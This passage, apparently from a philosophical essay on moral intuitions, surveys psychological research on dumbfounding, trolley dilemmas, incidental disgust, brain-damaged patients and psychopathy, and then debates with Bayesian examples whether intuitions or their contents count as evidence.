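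Kauppinen's *Moral Intuition in Philosophy and Psychology* (2012) emphasises that System 1 processes are varied, although the word "system" suggests a single mechanism. Understanding a sentence and falling for a stereotype are both quick and automatic, but the first usually leads to a true belief and the second often doesn't. Bedke adds that hunches and impulses are probably also products of System 1, even when no proposition seems true to the person who has them. So we learn little about a moral response from knowing that it came from System 1.

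### Fast judgments without seemings, and slow seemings

Kauppinen observes that it is intuitive that rainy summers increase sales of holidays in the sun. People accept this at once because of what they know about weather and holidays, so it is a fast judgment but not an intellectual seeming. Haidt cites research on a moral example, the halo effect, in which people assume that someone good-looking is also kind. This favourable judgment of character is sudden, and people are unaware of any steps in reaching it, so it fits Haidt's definition. But it depends on seeing the person and associating looks with character, so it does not fit Huemer's definition, which requires an intuition to come from thinking about a claim.

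A seeming can also form slowly. One of Bedke's examples, taken from Derek Parfit, compares a world of ten billion people who all have a high quality of life with a world of so many more people that its total well-being is greater, even though their lives are barely worth living. A reader may have to think for an afternoon about what the lives in the second world would be like before it seems to them that the first world is better. Because they are aware of having searched and compared, this is not an intuition by Haidt's definition, but it is by Huemer's, provided they did not infer the claim from other beliefs. Audi allows for such cases by saying that an intuition can be a conclusion of reflection, though not of inference.

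Kauppinen concludes that psychologists may not be studying intuitions in the philosophical sense if they do not separate seemings from other products of System 1. In the 2012 chapter he calls the beliefs that psychologists study "intuitions*" to mark the difference.

The best reply is that the two groups could be studying the same states for different purposes. Musschenga (2010), in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, agrees that Haidt's theory is about how people form moral beliefs, while philosophical intuitionism is about when those beliefs are justified. But he argues that the mental states involved may be similar. Someone who instantly condemns an act may find on reflection that the belief seems credible without support from any other belief. Kauppinen himself accepts that some automatic process produces philosophical intuitions, even if long reflection has to come first,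 so evidence about such processes could be relevant to those intuitions.

The reply is convincing for the footbridge case, which philosophers and psychologists both use, because at least some participants in these experiments very likely responded to it as Thomson's acquaintances did. But the reply shows only that some participants probably have the states that interest philosophers. An experimenter who records the answer "wrong" still can't tell whether a participant had a seeming or was repeating a rule learned in childhood. This is less of a problem for those who define intuitions as beliefs formed without conscious inference, since on their view both kinds of participant may have had an intuition.

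### People who cannot say why

The most famous evidence for Haidt's model comes from a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister travelling together in France. They decide to have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They both enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), Björklund, Haidt and Murphy presented this and other cases to about thirty students at the University of Virginia. An experimenter then argued against the reasons they gave, pointing out, for instance, that the contraception ruled out inbreeding.

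At first, 20 per cent of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was all right, and by the end 32 per cent did. The other two-thirds still condemned it, although many had run out of reasons. Haidt reports that people often end up saying, "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that people did have a reason, namely that they didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that having sex would not damage the siblings' relationship. The average rating was 25. It was 20 for the claim that having sex would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

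They then interviewed 28 students in roughly the original way. Of these, 21 condemned the act, and none of them changed their minds when the interviewer argued that it was harmless. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. But all 21 still thought the act would have bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume nobody was harmed.

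In a final study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no such reasons. Only 14 believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that it is acceptable to break a moral norm for fun if nobody is harmed. Four of the 14 nevertheless condemned the act. After interviews in which the researchers pointed out the conflict between their answers, only one still personally condemned the act and could not or would not resolve the conflict.

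In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues object that those last interviews pressured people to be consistent, which could have removed real cases of dumbfounding. They also argue that someone can endorse a reason a researcher offers without having judged the act wrong *for* that reason. In their first study they therefore excluded participants only if they had both mentioned a reason themselves and later endorsed it. Some of the remaining participants still condemned the act and admitted they had no reason.

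The rate depends a good deal on the method. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) reports an earlier series of studies by McHugh and colleagues. When an interviewer questioned participants, they admitted they had no reason in 17 per cent of cases. In two computer versions, the rates were 20 per cent for college students and 16 per cent for people recruited online.

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, later tested people outside the West. Half of 42 Chinese students, and 49 per cent of 181 Indian participants, gave a dumbfounded answer to at least one of four stories. The Indian participants chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" more often for pushing a person off a bridge to stop a trolley (26 per cent) than for the incest story (18 per cent). In a third sample of 253 people, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, between 9 and 19 per cent gave a dumbfounded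 answer to each of the four stories they read. Dumbfounding therefore appears to be real but much less common than the original interviews suggested.

These studies measure a verdict and whether the person can, or will, give a reason for it, but they don't measure a seeming. They count against the view that people always reach moral verdicts by conscious reasoning, but none of the main accounts of intuition implies that view. Ross and Audi would even expect people to have no argument for a basic moral truth, because they think such truths don't need one. The answer that incest is "just wrong" and the verdict on the surgeon both fit every account.

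McHugh and colleagues favour an explanation that fits the belief account quite well. They think people learn to classify acts as wrong by repeatedly treating them as wrong, until the classification becomes automatic. Since people seldom discuss taboo acts, they may never learn any reasons for classifying them this way. If this is correct, a fast judgment that incest is wrong is a learned habit, and people should also be dumbfounded about non-moral matters.

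The researchers also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they had based their judgments on reason and how far on "gut" feeling. In every sample, the average was higher for reason (5.1 to 5.6) than for gut feeling (3.4 to 4.3). These ratings may not count against Haidt and the sentimentalists, because the averages include people who were not dumbfounded, and participants answered after a series of questions about their reasons. Haidt had already warned that asking people to look for reasons can temporarily change their attitudes. The ratings also don't show who had an intellectual seeming, since a claim can seem true to someone who has nothing they would call a gut feeling.

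### Greene's dilemmas

Joshua Greene proposed that the two systems tend to produce judgments that fit different moral theories. According to his dual-process theory, the judgment that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge typically comes from a fast emotional reaction, and the judgment that one should push him to save the five comes from slower reasoning about harms and benefits.

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene and colleagues scanned the brains of two groups of nine people while they considered dilemmas. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the harm was close and personal, as in the footbridge case, than when it was remote, as when someone diverts a trolley with a switch. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer than those who rejected it. In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalyzed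 the data and traced this difference to a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the harm.

A later experiment did not rely on that comparison. In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2008), Greene and colleagues had people answer dilemmas while also watching for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers, such as that one should push the man, by about three-quarters of a second but did not slow the opposite answers, as one would expect if utilitarian answers need more attention. However, people gave utilitarian answers just as often with the extra task as without it.

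The scans record brain activity, and the load experiment records verdicts and response times. A slow "push him" could come from overruling a seeming, resisting an inclination or weighing two beliefs, as could the delays that Shtulman and Valcarcel found for scientific statements. The scans don't distinguish between these possibilities either, since an area associated with emotion could be active because the intuition is an emotion or because it caused one. In *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018) argue that psychological evidence matters more to moral epistemology than neural evidence.

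A fast process also need not be emotional. As Kauppinen explains, John Mikhail and Marc Hauser think people judge such cases by applying unconscious moral rules, much as speakers apply rules of grammar. On their view, the quick, automatic verdict on the footbridge comes from a computation. That would fit Ludwig's comparison of intuition to linguistic competence at least as well as it would fit sentimentalism.

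Greene has used his results to argue against theories that forbid pushing the man. In later work he traced the negative reaction to the use of personal force, such as a push, and argued that using such force makes no moral difference. Kauppinen replies that utilitarian reasoning also relies on what looks like an intuition, that it is better to save more people than fewer, other things being equal. If so, people who slowly conclude that they should push the man are also drawing on an intuition, and comparing fast and slow verdicts does not separate those that rest on intuitions from those that don't.

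### Asking for two answers

If the thought that it is better to save five people than one is intuitive, some people should reach the utilitarian verdict quickly. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this in *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019) by asking participants to answer each dilemma twice. For the first answer, they had very little time and had to remember a pattern of dots, which was meant to prevent them from deliberating. They then saw the dilemma again and could take as long as they liked to give a final answer.

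If Greene's theory is right, people who end up giving the utilitarian answer often start with the opposite one and correct it. But Bago and De Neys found that these people had usually given the utilitarian answer at first too. They suggest that the dilemmas prompt both a utilitarian intuition and an opposing one, and that the stronger one determines the first answer.

This is good evidence that people don't need slow reasoning to reach a utilitarian verdict. It is weaker evidence that they have a utilitarian *intuition* in the philosophers' sense, because Bago and De Neys can observe only which answer came first. The deadline and the dots limit how much participants can deliberate, but participants can still rely on beliefs they already hold.

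Anna, the utilitarian to whom the shove still seems wrong, has defended her theory for twenty years. She could probably answer "push him" within a few seconds while remembering the dots, and she would give the same answer after thinking it over. Her results would look like those of someone to whom pushing the man had seemed right from the start. Her quick answer might even count as an intuition by Haidt's definition, if she felt some approval as she gave it. But it would express the belief that conflicts with her intuition, and an experimenter couldn't tell from her two answers that the shove seemed wrong to her both times.

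## What experiments and patient studies show about emotion in moral judgment

Psychologists study the role of emotion in moral judgment by making people feel disgust while they judge a case, or by comparing healthy people with patients whose emotional responses are impaired. Sentimentalists can cite much of this work, but it is relevant to several different claims about emotion.

### Accompanying, influencing and constituting

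The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A handyman called J. spends a whole day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows. The work is worth more than 600 euros, but J. asks for nothing. A few days later the neighbour suggests they take a diving course together, which costs about 150 euros. J. says he would love to but can't afford it, and the neighbour goes alone. Most readers feel annoyed with the neighbour and think he has treated J. badly.

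One claim is that emotion *accompanies* the intuition, perhaps because readers get annoyed once it strikes them that the neighbour has wronged J. Another is that emotion *influences* the intuition, so that the neighbour's conduct would seem less bad, or not bad at all, to a reader who felt no emotion. Kauppinen makes the further claim that emotion *constitutes* the intuition, so that feeling indignant at the neighbour is having the intuition that he acted wrongly.

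Showing that emotion influences moral intuitions would not show that it constitutes them. A cold affects how food tastes, but the taste doesn't consist of the cold. If emotion does constitute moral intuitions, someone who can't feel the relevant emotions can't have those intuitions. But this doesn't imply that an unrelated feeling will produce an intuition. For Kauppinen, a moral emotion is a feeling *towards* a person or an act, so nausea from a bad smell is not disapproval of anything.

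Psychologists mostly study whether emotions accompany moral judgments and whether they influence them. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, distinguish three hypotheses: that moral judgments produce disgust, that disgust makes moral judgments harsher (amplification), and that disgust leads people to condemn acts they would otherwise consider morally neutral (moralization). The last two are forms of influence.

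Some evidence suggests that disgust accompanies moral disapproval. People who have just read about a wrong are more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving". But people often say "disgusted" when they mean "angry", and *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Mancini, 2025) still treats it as unresolved whether wrongdoing causes physical disgust or whether "moral disgust" is only a way of speaking. Either way, every account of intuition allows emotions to accompany moral intuitions.

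Disgust is useful for testing whether emotion influences moral judgment because something like a bad smell can disgust people without making them think of wrongdoing. People usually get angry because they think someone has offended them, so an experimenter who makes participants angry may also make them think about wrongdoing.

### Hypnosis and the student council

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotized 64 highly suggestible people and told them that they would feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, and that they would forget this instruction. The word was "take" for half of the groups and "often" for the others. Participants then read stories and rated how wrong the acts in them were, on a line that the researchers scored from 0 to 100. Each story had two versions with the same meaning, one using each word.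 A corrupt congressman, for instance, "will take bribes" in one and "is often bribed" in the other.

The analysis covered the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. They gave an average rating of 73.9 when a story contained their word and 64.7 when it didn't. The difference varied a good deal between stories. For a sexual relationship between second cousins, the rating rose from 43 to 68, but for a man who ate his dead dog it stayed at about 65. In a second experiment, with 63 such people, the averages were 73.4 and 69.6, and this difference was statistically significant on one test but not another.

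The second experiment also included a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, tries to choose discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. The average wrongness rating was 2.7 when the story left out the participant's word and 14.0 when it included it. One person explained, "It just seems like he's up to something." A rating of 14 is still close to the end of the scale marked "not at all morally wrong", so most participants may have seen nothing wrong with what Dan did, even though the increase looks like moralization.

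Another participant felt confused, "as if something was telling me that there was a problem with the story". McGahhey and Van Leeuwen describe a very similar vague unease, which they say people have to interpret before they can say what is wrong. This participant's unease came from hypnosis and had nothing to do with the story.

Each account can explain these results. A sentimentalist can say that some participants came to feel disgusted *by Dan*, so his behaviour seemed wrong to them. A defender of intellectual seemings can say that the nausea distorted how his behaviour seemed. On the belief account, participants took the nausea as a sign that Dan had done something wrong, and so came to believe that he had. Wheatley and Haidt come closest to this last explanation when they say that participants used their disgust as information about the act. Even a large and reliable effect of disgust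 would therefore not show what an intuition is.

### A small effect that may not exist

Later experiments induced disgust without hypnosis. In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) used a foul-smelling spray, a filthy workspace, memories of something disgusting, and a scene from *Trainspotting* in which a man searches a filthy toilet. Disgust made some people's moral judgments harsher in all four experiments, but in three of them it affected only people who tend to notice their own bodily sensations.

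In one of Schnall's studies, people who washed their hands after watching the *Trainspotting* scene judged less harshly than people who didn't. Landy and Goodwin report that Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated this study in 2014 with enough participants to have a 99 per cent chance of detecting the effect, but found no difference.

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished experiments, with about 5,000 participants in all. On average, disgust made moral judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which would account for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's judgments. The average was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers had more trouble publishing studies that found nothing. When Landy and Goodwin used a statistical method to correct the published results for this bias, the effect disappeared (−0.01).

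They regard 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the methods used to induce disgust may also provoke moral disapproval. Viewers may disapprove of the addict in *Trainspotting*, and someone who has to work at a greasy desk may resent the experimenter.

Disgusting tastes and smells had a larger effect than disgusting pictures or memories. In a 2011 study by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, for example, 57 people drank something bitter, something sweet or water before making moral judgments. Those who had the bitter drink judged more harshly than the others by more than a standard deviation.

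In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (2020), Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated this study with 1,137 people in eleven samples from the United States and Europe. On average, people rated the bitter drink, a herbal remedy called Swedish Bitters, 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, against 1.4 for water. But the average wrongness ratings were 70.7 after the bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch.

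Schnall and others have argued that disgust affects people's judgments only if they don't suspect a connection. Among participants who hadn't guessed the purpose of the study, those who drank bitters judged more harshly than those who drank water (72.4 against 67.9). But those who drank punch judged almost as harshly as those who drank bitters (72.2), so disgust probably doesn't explain the difference.

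The evidence for moralization is no better. Landy and Goodwin found an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations in 13 studies of harmless acts, but again the effect in unpublished studies was smaller and not significant. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports two further experiments, with 87 and 510 participants. Disgust did not make people condemn neutral acts or judge wrong acts more harshly, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis that it has no effect.

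People who are easily disgusted tend to be harsher moral judges. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23. But this correlation doesn't show that feeling disgusted makes anyone harsher. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may pay more attention to things like dog mess on the pavement, and so feel disgusted more often. Landy and Piazza report in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust* that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts extreme judgments, including judgments that aren't about morality, so perhaps some people react strongly to most things.

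These failures count against the idea that any passing bad feeling will noticeably affect a person's moral judgments. They barely weaken Kauppinen's account, because someone who has just drunk something foul, and knows that the drink caused their disgust, has no reason to feel disgusted by the congressman. The failures don't favour the rival accounts either, since nausea could also affect seemings and beliefs.

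Disgust at the act itself would be a better test. Landy and Goodwin describe a 2011 study by Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman that used dilemmas in which someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. People's beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their verdicts better than their disgust at the incest and their sympathy for the potential victims did. This is a problem for the view that the strongest emotion determines the verdict. Kauppinen can reply that a verdict may express a belief that conflicts with the person's intuition. The incest may still have seemed wrong to people who concluded that it was the right choice, just as the shove still seems wrong to Anna.

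### Patients with dulled social emotions

If moral intuitions are emotions, people should lose them when they lose the relevant emotions. Studying people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, comes close to testing this. They usually keep their general intelligence and their knowledge of moral rules, but feel much less compassion, shame and guilt.

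Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six such patients, all of whom had suffered the damage as adults. A clinician rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as mildly to moderately impaired. All six had abnormally weak sweat responses to emotionally charged pictures. The researchers compared them with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people.

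Everyone answered questions about 50 scenarios.

| Type of scenario | Number | Example | How the six patients answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | | Much as the others did |
| Impersonal moral | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | Much as the others did |
| Personal, low-conflict | 8 | Abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | Rejected the act every time, like nearly everyone else |
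| Personal, high-conflict | 13 | Smothering one's baby to save a number of people | More likely to approve of the act |

On the high-conflict dilemmas, the odds that a patient would approve were 4.7 times those for a healthy participant and 5.4 times those for someone with other brain damage. With only six patients, these figures are imprecise, but the patients approved more often than both other groups in all 13 dilemmas. Several later studies found a similar pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites some of them, along with similar findings for people with frontal head injuries or a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

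A sentimentalist would expect this pattern. On this view, the patients lack compassion and guilt, so smothering the baby no longer seems wrong to them, and they are left with the belief that it is better to save more lives. But a defender of intellectual seemings can say that emotion normally strengthens the seeming, or that the act still seems wrong to the patients but this no longer holds them back. On the belief account, healthy people treat their horror as a reason to believe the act is wrong, and the patients feel no such horror. The question was worded "Would you ... in order to ...?", so a patient could have answered "yes" while believing the act was wrong.

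The patients' answers to the low-conflict dilemmas show that a person can reach ordinary moral verdicts with very little social emotion. An independent group of healthy people rated the acts in these dilemmas as just as emotional as those in the high-conflict ones, yet the patients rejected every one. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on moral rules they already knew. Those rules agree about a parent who abandons a baby for convenience, but they conflict when smothering a baby would save other people. This result fits Kauppinen's view that people can hold moral beliefs without feeling anything, and it fits the belief account equally well.

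### What else the damage changes

The argument from these patients assumes that they differ from other people mainly in feeling less, but their behaviour in the ultimatum game suggests otherwise. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People with the same kind of damage reject unfair offers more often than others do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* therefore doubts that altered emotional responsiveness can simply explain both these rejections and the patients' responses to moral dilemmas, and points out that the game involves real money while the dilemmas are hypothetical. Koenigs and colleagues answer that the damage dulls concern for other people but leaves patients quick to anger when provoked.

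If this is right, the patients' reactions reflect something like Kauppinen's distinction between personal resentment and moral disapproval. They get angry when someone cheats them but feel little on behalf of strangers in a story. However, we can't tell from a rejected offer whether it seemed *wrong* to the patient or merely infuriating.

Patients with this damage also give less weight to other people's intentions. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, they judge attempted and accidental harms mainly by the outcome. For example, they may judge a failed attempt to poison a colleague less harshly because nobody was hurt. Such judgments may differ from other people's because the patients think about the case differently, whatever they feel. Researchers disagree about what the damaged area contributes to moral judgment.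 Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, argue that it helps to regulate emotions, while Shenhav and Greene think it integrates considerations into an overall judgment.

Measuring emotion during the task provides more direct evidence. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a study by Moretto and colleagues in which healthy people with stronger sweat responses to the dilemmas were less willing to endorse harming someone for the greater good. Patients with ventromedial damage showed no such response before endorsing the harm.

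McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the reverse in people with damage to the hippocampus, an area important for memory. These patients approved of sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did, and had stronger sweat responses.

Stronger emotional responses are associated with rejecting the harm and weaker ones with accepting it, as one would expect if emotion influences these verdicts. But the same pattern would appear if people became upset because they had a strong intellectual seeming that the act is wrong. The patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage are some evidence against this explanation, because a loss of emotion appears to have changed their answers. This evidence is weaker if the damage also changed how they understood the cases.

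### Moral beliefs without moral intuitions

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose main features include callousness and a lack of guilt. Cima and colleagues reported in 2010 that people with psychopathy judge moral dilemmas much as other people do. A belief theorist would predict this, since someone can learn that killing is wrong without caring about it. A defender of intellectual seemings would predict it too, if psychopathy leaves the intellect intact. This finding is a problem for anyone who holds that moral *judgments* are emotions.

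It also makes the results from the brain-damaged patients harder to interpret. If the patients' lack of guilt and compassion explains why they approve of smothering the baby, people with psychopathy should approve of it unusually often too. If they don't, perhaps something else about the brain damage changed the patients' answers, or perhaps people with psychopathy have learned which answers others expect.

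Kauppinen suggests that people with psychopathy may have moral beliefs but no moral intuitions. They could believe that torture is wrong, perhaps because others have told them so, but its wrongness never strikes them as it does other people. On this view, their ordinary verdicts express beliefs, so they are not evidence for or against sentimentalism. The suggestion needs to be tested some other way.

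Asking people with psychopathy whether torture *seems* wrong to them, or whether they only believe that it is, may not reveal whether they have moral intuitions. Some might lie. Others might misunderstand the question, since a person who has never had a moral intuition could easily take "it seems wrong" to mean "I think it's wrong".

Testing people with psychopathy on pairs of unfamiliar cases would be more revealing. Many people condemn pushing someone off the footbridge but accept diverting the trolley, and hardly anyone learns a rule in childhood that separates the two. Someone with moral beliefs but no intuitions should therefore find it hard to tell the cases apart, especially in new versions they haven't heard discussed. If people with psychopathy separated such cases as quickly and sharply as everyone else, with no measurable emotional response, they would seem to have something very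 like a moral intuition without the emotion.

Kauppinen could reply that the participants felt a calm passion too faint to measure, or that they worked out the difference from other beliefs. Researchers could make the second explanation less plausible by giving participants little time and an unrelated task to do at the same time, as Bago and De Neys did. The faint passion is harder to rule out, but people known for their lack of moral feeling are not very likely to have just enough of it to produce normal verdicts.

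A different test would start from Kauppinen's report that survivors' descriptions of Hiroshima made him more confident that the bombing was wrong. Researchers could ask people with and without psychopathy how sure they are that such an act is wrong, give them similar testimony, and ask again. Kauppinen should expect less change in those who feel little as they read. A defender of intellectual seemings might say that callous readers pay less attention to the victims, so researchers would also need to check how much of the testimony each person had taken in.

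## Whether the evidence is the mental state or the proposition

A critic of act utilitarianism can argue from the transplant case in two ways. One argument is about the operation:

1. It is wrong for the surgeon to take the young man's organs.
2. If act utilitarianism were true, it would not be wrong.
3. So act utilitarianism is false.

The other is about the people who consider the operation:

1. People who consider the operation find it wrong.
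2. They would be less likely to find it wrong if it were permissible.
3. So the operation is probably wrong, and act utilitarianism is probably false.

The two premises about the operation entail that act utilitarianism is false, and neither mentions anyone's mind. The argument about people starts from a fact that utilitarians can accept, but that fact supports the conclusion only to some degree.

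Psychologism about evidence is the view that an intuition supplies the kind of evidence used in the argument about people, namely the fact that someone has the intuition. According to propositionalism, the evidence is the proposition intuited, here that the operation is wrong.

Everyone agrees that intuitings are evidence of something. Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, gives the example of Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that can give people any experience they want. If most people's first impulse is to refuse to plug in, that is evidence against the psychological theory that people care only about pleasure. Philosophers disagree about whether finding it wrong to plug in is evidence that it *is* wrong.

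### States as evidence for their own contents

If you seem to see that it is raining, that is a reason to think it is raining, unless you have grounds to distrust your eyes. Goldman and Pust, in *Philosophical Theory and Intuitional Evidence* (1998), call a kind of mental state a basic evidential state if being in it is evidence that its content is true, unless there are grounds to distrust it. Seeming to see and seeming to remember are standard examples. A kind of state qualifies only if it reliably indicates that its contents are true, so the intuition that the surgeon acts wrongly is evidence for its content only if intuitions like it are usually right.

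Goldman and Pust thought intuitions could best meet this condition if they were about the concepts of the person who has them. My reaction to the surgeon would then be evidence of what I count as wrong. That makes its reliability easy to explain, since my concept of wrongness presumably helps to produce the reaction. But a utilitarian can agree that most people's concept of wrongness condemns the surgeon and still think he ought to operate. In *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions* (2001), Pust no longer found this defence entirely satisfactory.

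Climenhaga (2018), in *Intuitions are Used as Evidence in Philosophy*, defends a form of psychologism that does not make ethics a study of concepts. He counts one thing as evidence for another if it makes the other more probable, given what we already know. So the fact that people find the operation wrong is evidence that it is wrong, if they are more likely to find it wrong if it is than if it is not.

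Climenhaga argues that philosophers' use of intuitions as evidence explains several of their habits. They tend to believe what they find intuitive, and they reject a theory more confidently when they have several different kinds of counterexample. They also try to explain away intuitions that conflict with their theories. Oxford University Press' *Is it right to use intuition as evidence?* (2019) illustrates this last habit with a wartime medic who secretly kills a soldier who has toothache and uses his organs to save five others. A utilitarian might say that readers condemn the medic because they confuse his case with ordinary ones, where people would stop going to the doctor if such killings became common. The utilitarian would hardly need this explanation if the intuition were not evidence.

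A propositionalist could answer that the utilitarian only wants to show how so many people came to hold a false belief, as a historian might explain why a town believed a rumour. But the historian has to explain the town's belief because it would otherwise be some reason to think the rumour was true, so this answer concedes much of what Climenhaga is arguing for.

### An example with numbers

Let p be the proposition that the operation is wrong. Suppose that someone gives p a probability of 0.5 before considering the case, and that they have a 0.8 chance of finding the operation wrong if p is true and a 0.3 chance if p is false. These invented figures illustrate how differently intuitings and intuited propositions work as evidence.

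If the person does find the operation wrong, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of p:

(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73

In a hypothetical set of a hundred moral claims, half are true. Forty of the true claims and fifteen of the false ones strike a person as true. So if a claim strikes that person as true, the chance that it is true is 40 in 55.

A second, equally reliable person might also find the operation wrong. If the two reactions are independent, meaning that one person's mistakes do not make the other's more likely, the second person will agree about 32 of the 40 true claims and, on average, 4.5 of the 15 false ones. The probability of p then rises to 32 in 36.5, or about 0.88. But if the second person simply repeats the first person's view, they will agree about all 55 claims, and the probability of p stays at 0.73.

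Act utilitarianism implies that p is false. Suppose act utilitarianism has a prior probability of 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for other theories that permit the operation. Suppose also that people are equally likely to have the intuition whichever of these theories is true.

| Evidence | Probability that the operation is wrong | Probability of act utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.40 |
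| One person finds it wrong | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Two people independently find it wrong | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| One person finds it wrong and another repeats this | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| One person finds it wrong and another, independently, does not | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| The proposition that it is wrong | 1 | 0 |

The last row differs from the others because anything a person takes as evidence gets a probability of 1. If p itself is the evidence, it refutes every theory inconsistent with p, however probable that theory was before. Further intuitions about the case then can't make any difference.

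The rows about people fit Climenhaga's observations better. Critics of utilitarianism look for more than one counterexample, and they prefer varied ones. If p were already certain, they would have no use for a second. Their search for varied counterexamples makes sense if the evidence is a set of reactions, because a person's reactions to ten stories about stolen organs probably share the same faults, while their reaction to a broken promise may not.

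A utilitarian can weaken the evidence for p by explaining the intuition away. If readers confuse the medic with ordinary doctors, they are likely to condemn him even if he acts rightly. Raising the chance that they condemn him when he acts rightly from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the probability of p from 0.73 to 0.57, and raising it to 0.8 returns the probability of p to 0.5.

An intuition can also be evidence for someone who reasonably goes on rejecting it. Suppose Anna, the utilitarian to whom the shove from the footbridge still seems wrong, gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that it is wrong before considering her own reaction. With the same chances as before, her reaction should raise this probability to 0.4. She should be less sure of her theory, but she can still think the shove is probably right.

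### Getting from a reaction to the surgeon's act

Williamson objects that psychologism leaves philosophers with the wrong evidence, because on this view "our evidence in philosophy amounts only to psychological facts about ourselves" (2007, quoted in Cekiera 2024, *Intuition as a Source of Evidence in Philosophy*). The gap problem is that most moral philosophers want to know what surgeons may do, and it is not obvious how facts about our own minds could be evidence about that.

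Williamson (2004) thinks that scepticism drives people into this position. Someone who says that there is a table in the room may, when a sceptic challenges them, say only that there appears to be one. Similarly, a reader who says that the surgeon acts wrongly may, when a utilitarian questions them, retreat to "it seems wrong to me". The utilitarian will grant this, and the reader then has to get from a fact about their own mind to a conclusion about the surgeon. Williamson advises against retreating. He argues that people retreat because they want evidence that they can always identify without difficulty, and that this ideal is impossible.

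Gilbert Harman's 1977 argument, which Pust reconstructs, makes the gap look especially wide in ethics. To explain a physicist's observation, we usually have to mention something physical that the physicist detected. But Harman thinks we can explain why someone condemns the surgeon by mentioning only the moral principles that the person tacitly accepts, without supposing that the operation is wrong. If its wrongness makes no difference to people's reactions, they are equally likely to condemn the surgeon whether or not it is wrong, and p stays at 0.5.

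Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts can help explain moral judgments. In another of Harman's examples, you see children setting fire to a cat and immediately judge that they are doing something wrong. Sturgeon points out that if they had not been doing something wrong, they would have been doing something else, perhaps stroking the cat, and you would not have condemned them.

Pust answers that this does not work for the surgeon, because the story specifies what he does. To ask whether readers would condemn the operation even if it weren't wrong, we have to imagine the same patients, refusal and killing, and change only whether the killing is wrong. This is impossible if moral properties depend on non-moral ones, as Sturgeon himself assumes.

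The same problem affects the 0.3 chance that someone would find the operation wrong "if p is false". This figure makes more sense as the share of false moral claims that would strike the person as true. But to measure that share, we would have to know which moral claims are false without relying on intuitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that we cannot demand such a check for every source of evidence, because whatever we used as a check would need checking too. This is a fair defence of intuitions, but it leaves anyone who uses Climenhaga's method to estimate the crucial figures without a way to test them.

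Pust has a different reply to Harman. He thinks Harman's argument depends on the general principle that, apart from claims about our own judgments, we are justified in believing only what helps explain why we make the judgments we do. This principle is a claim about justification, and its truth does not seem to explain anyone's judgments. By its own standard, then, nobody is justified in believing it. This is a strong objection to the principle, but it leaves open how a reader's reaction could be connected to the wrongness of the operation.

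### Why this proposition counts

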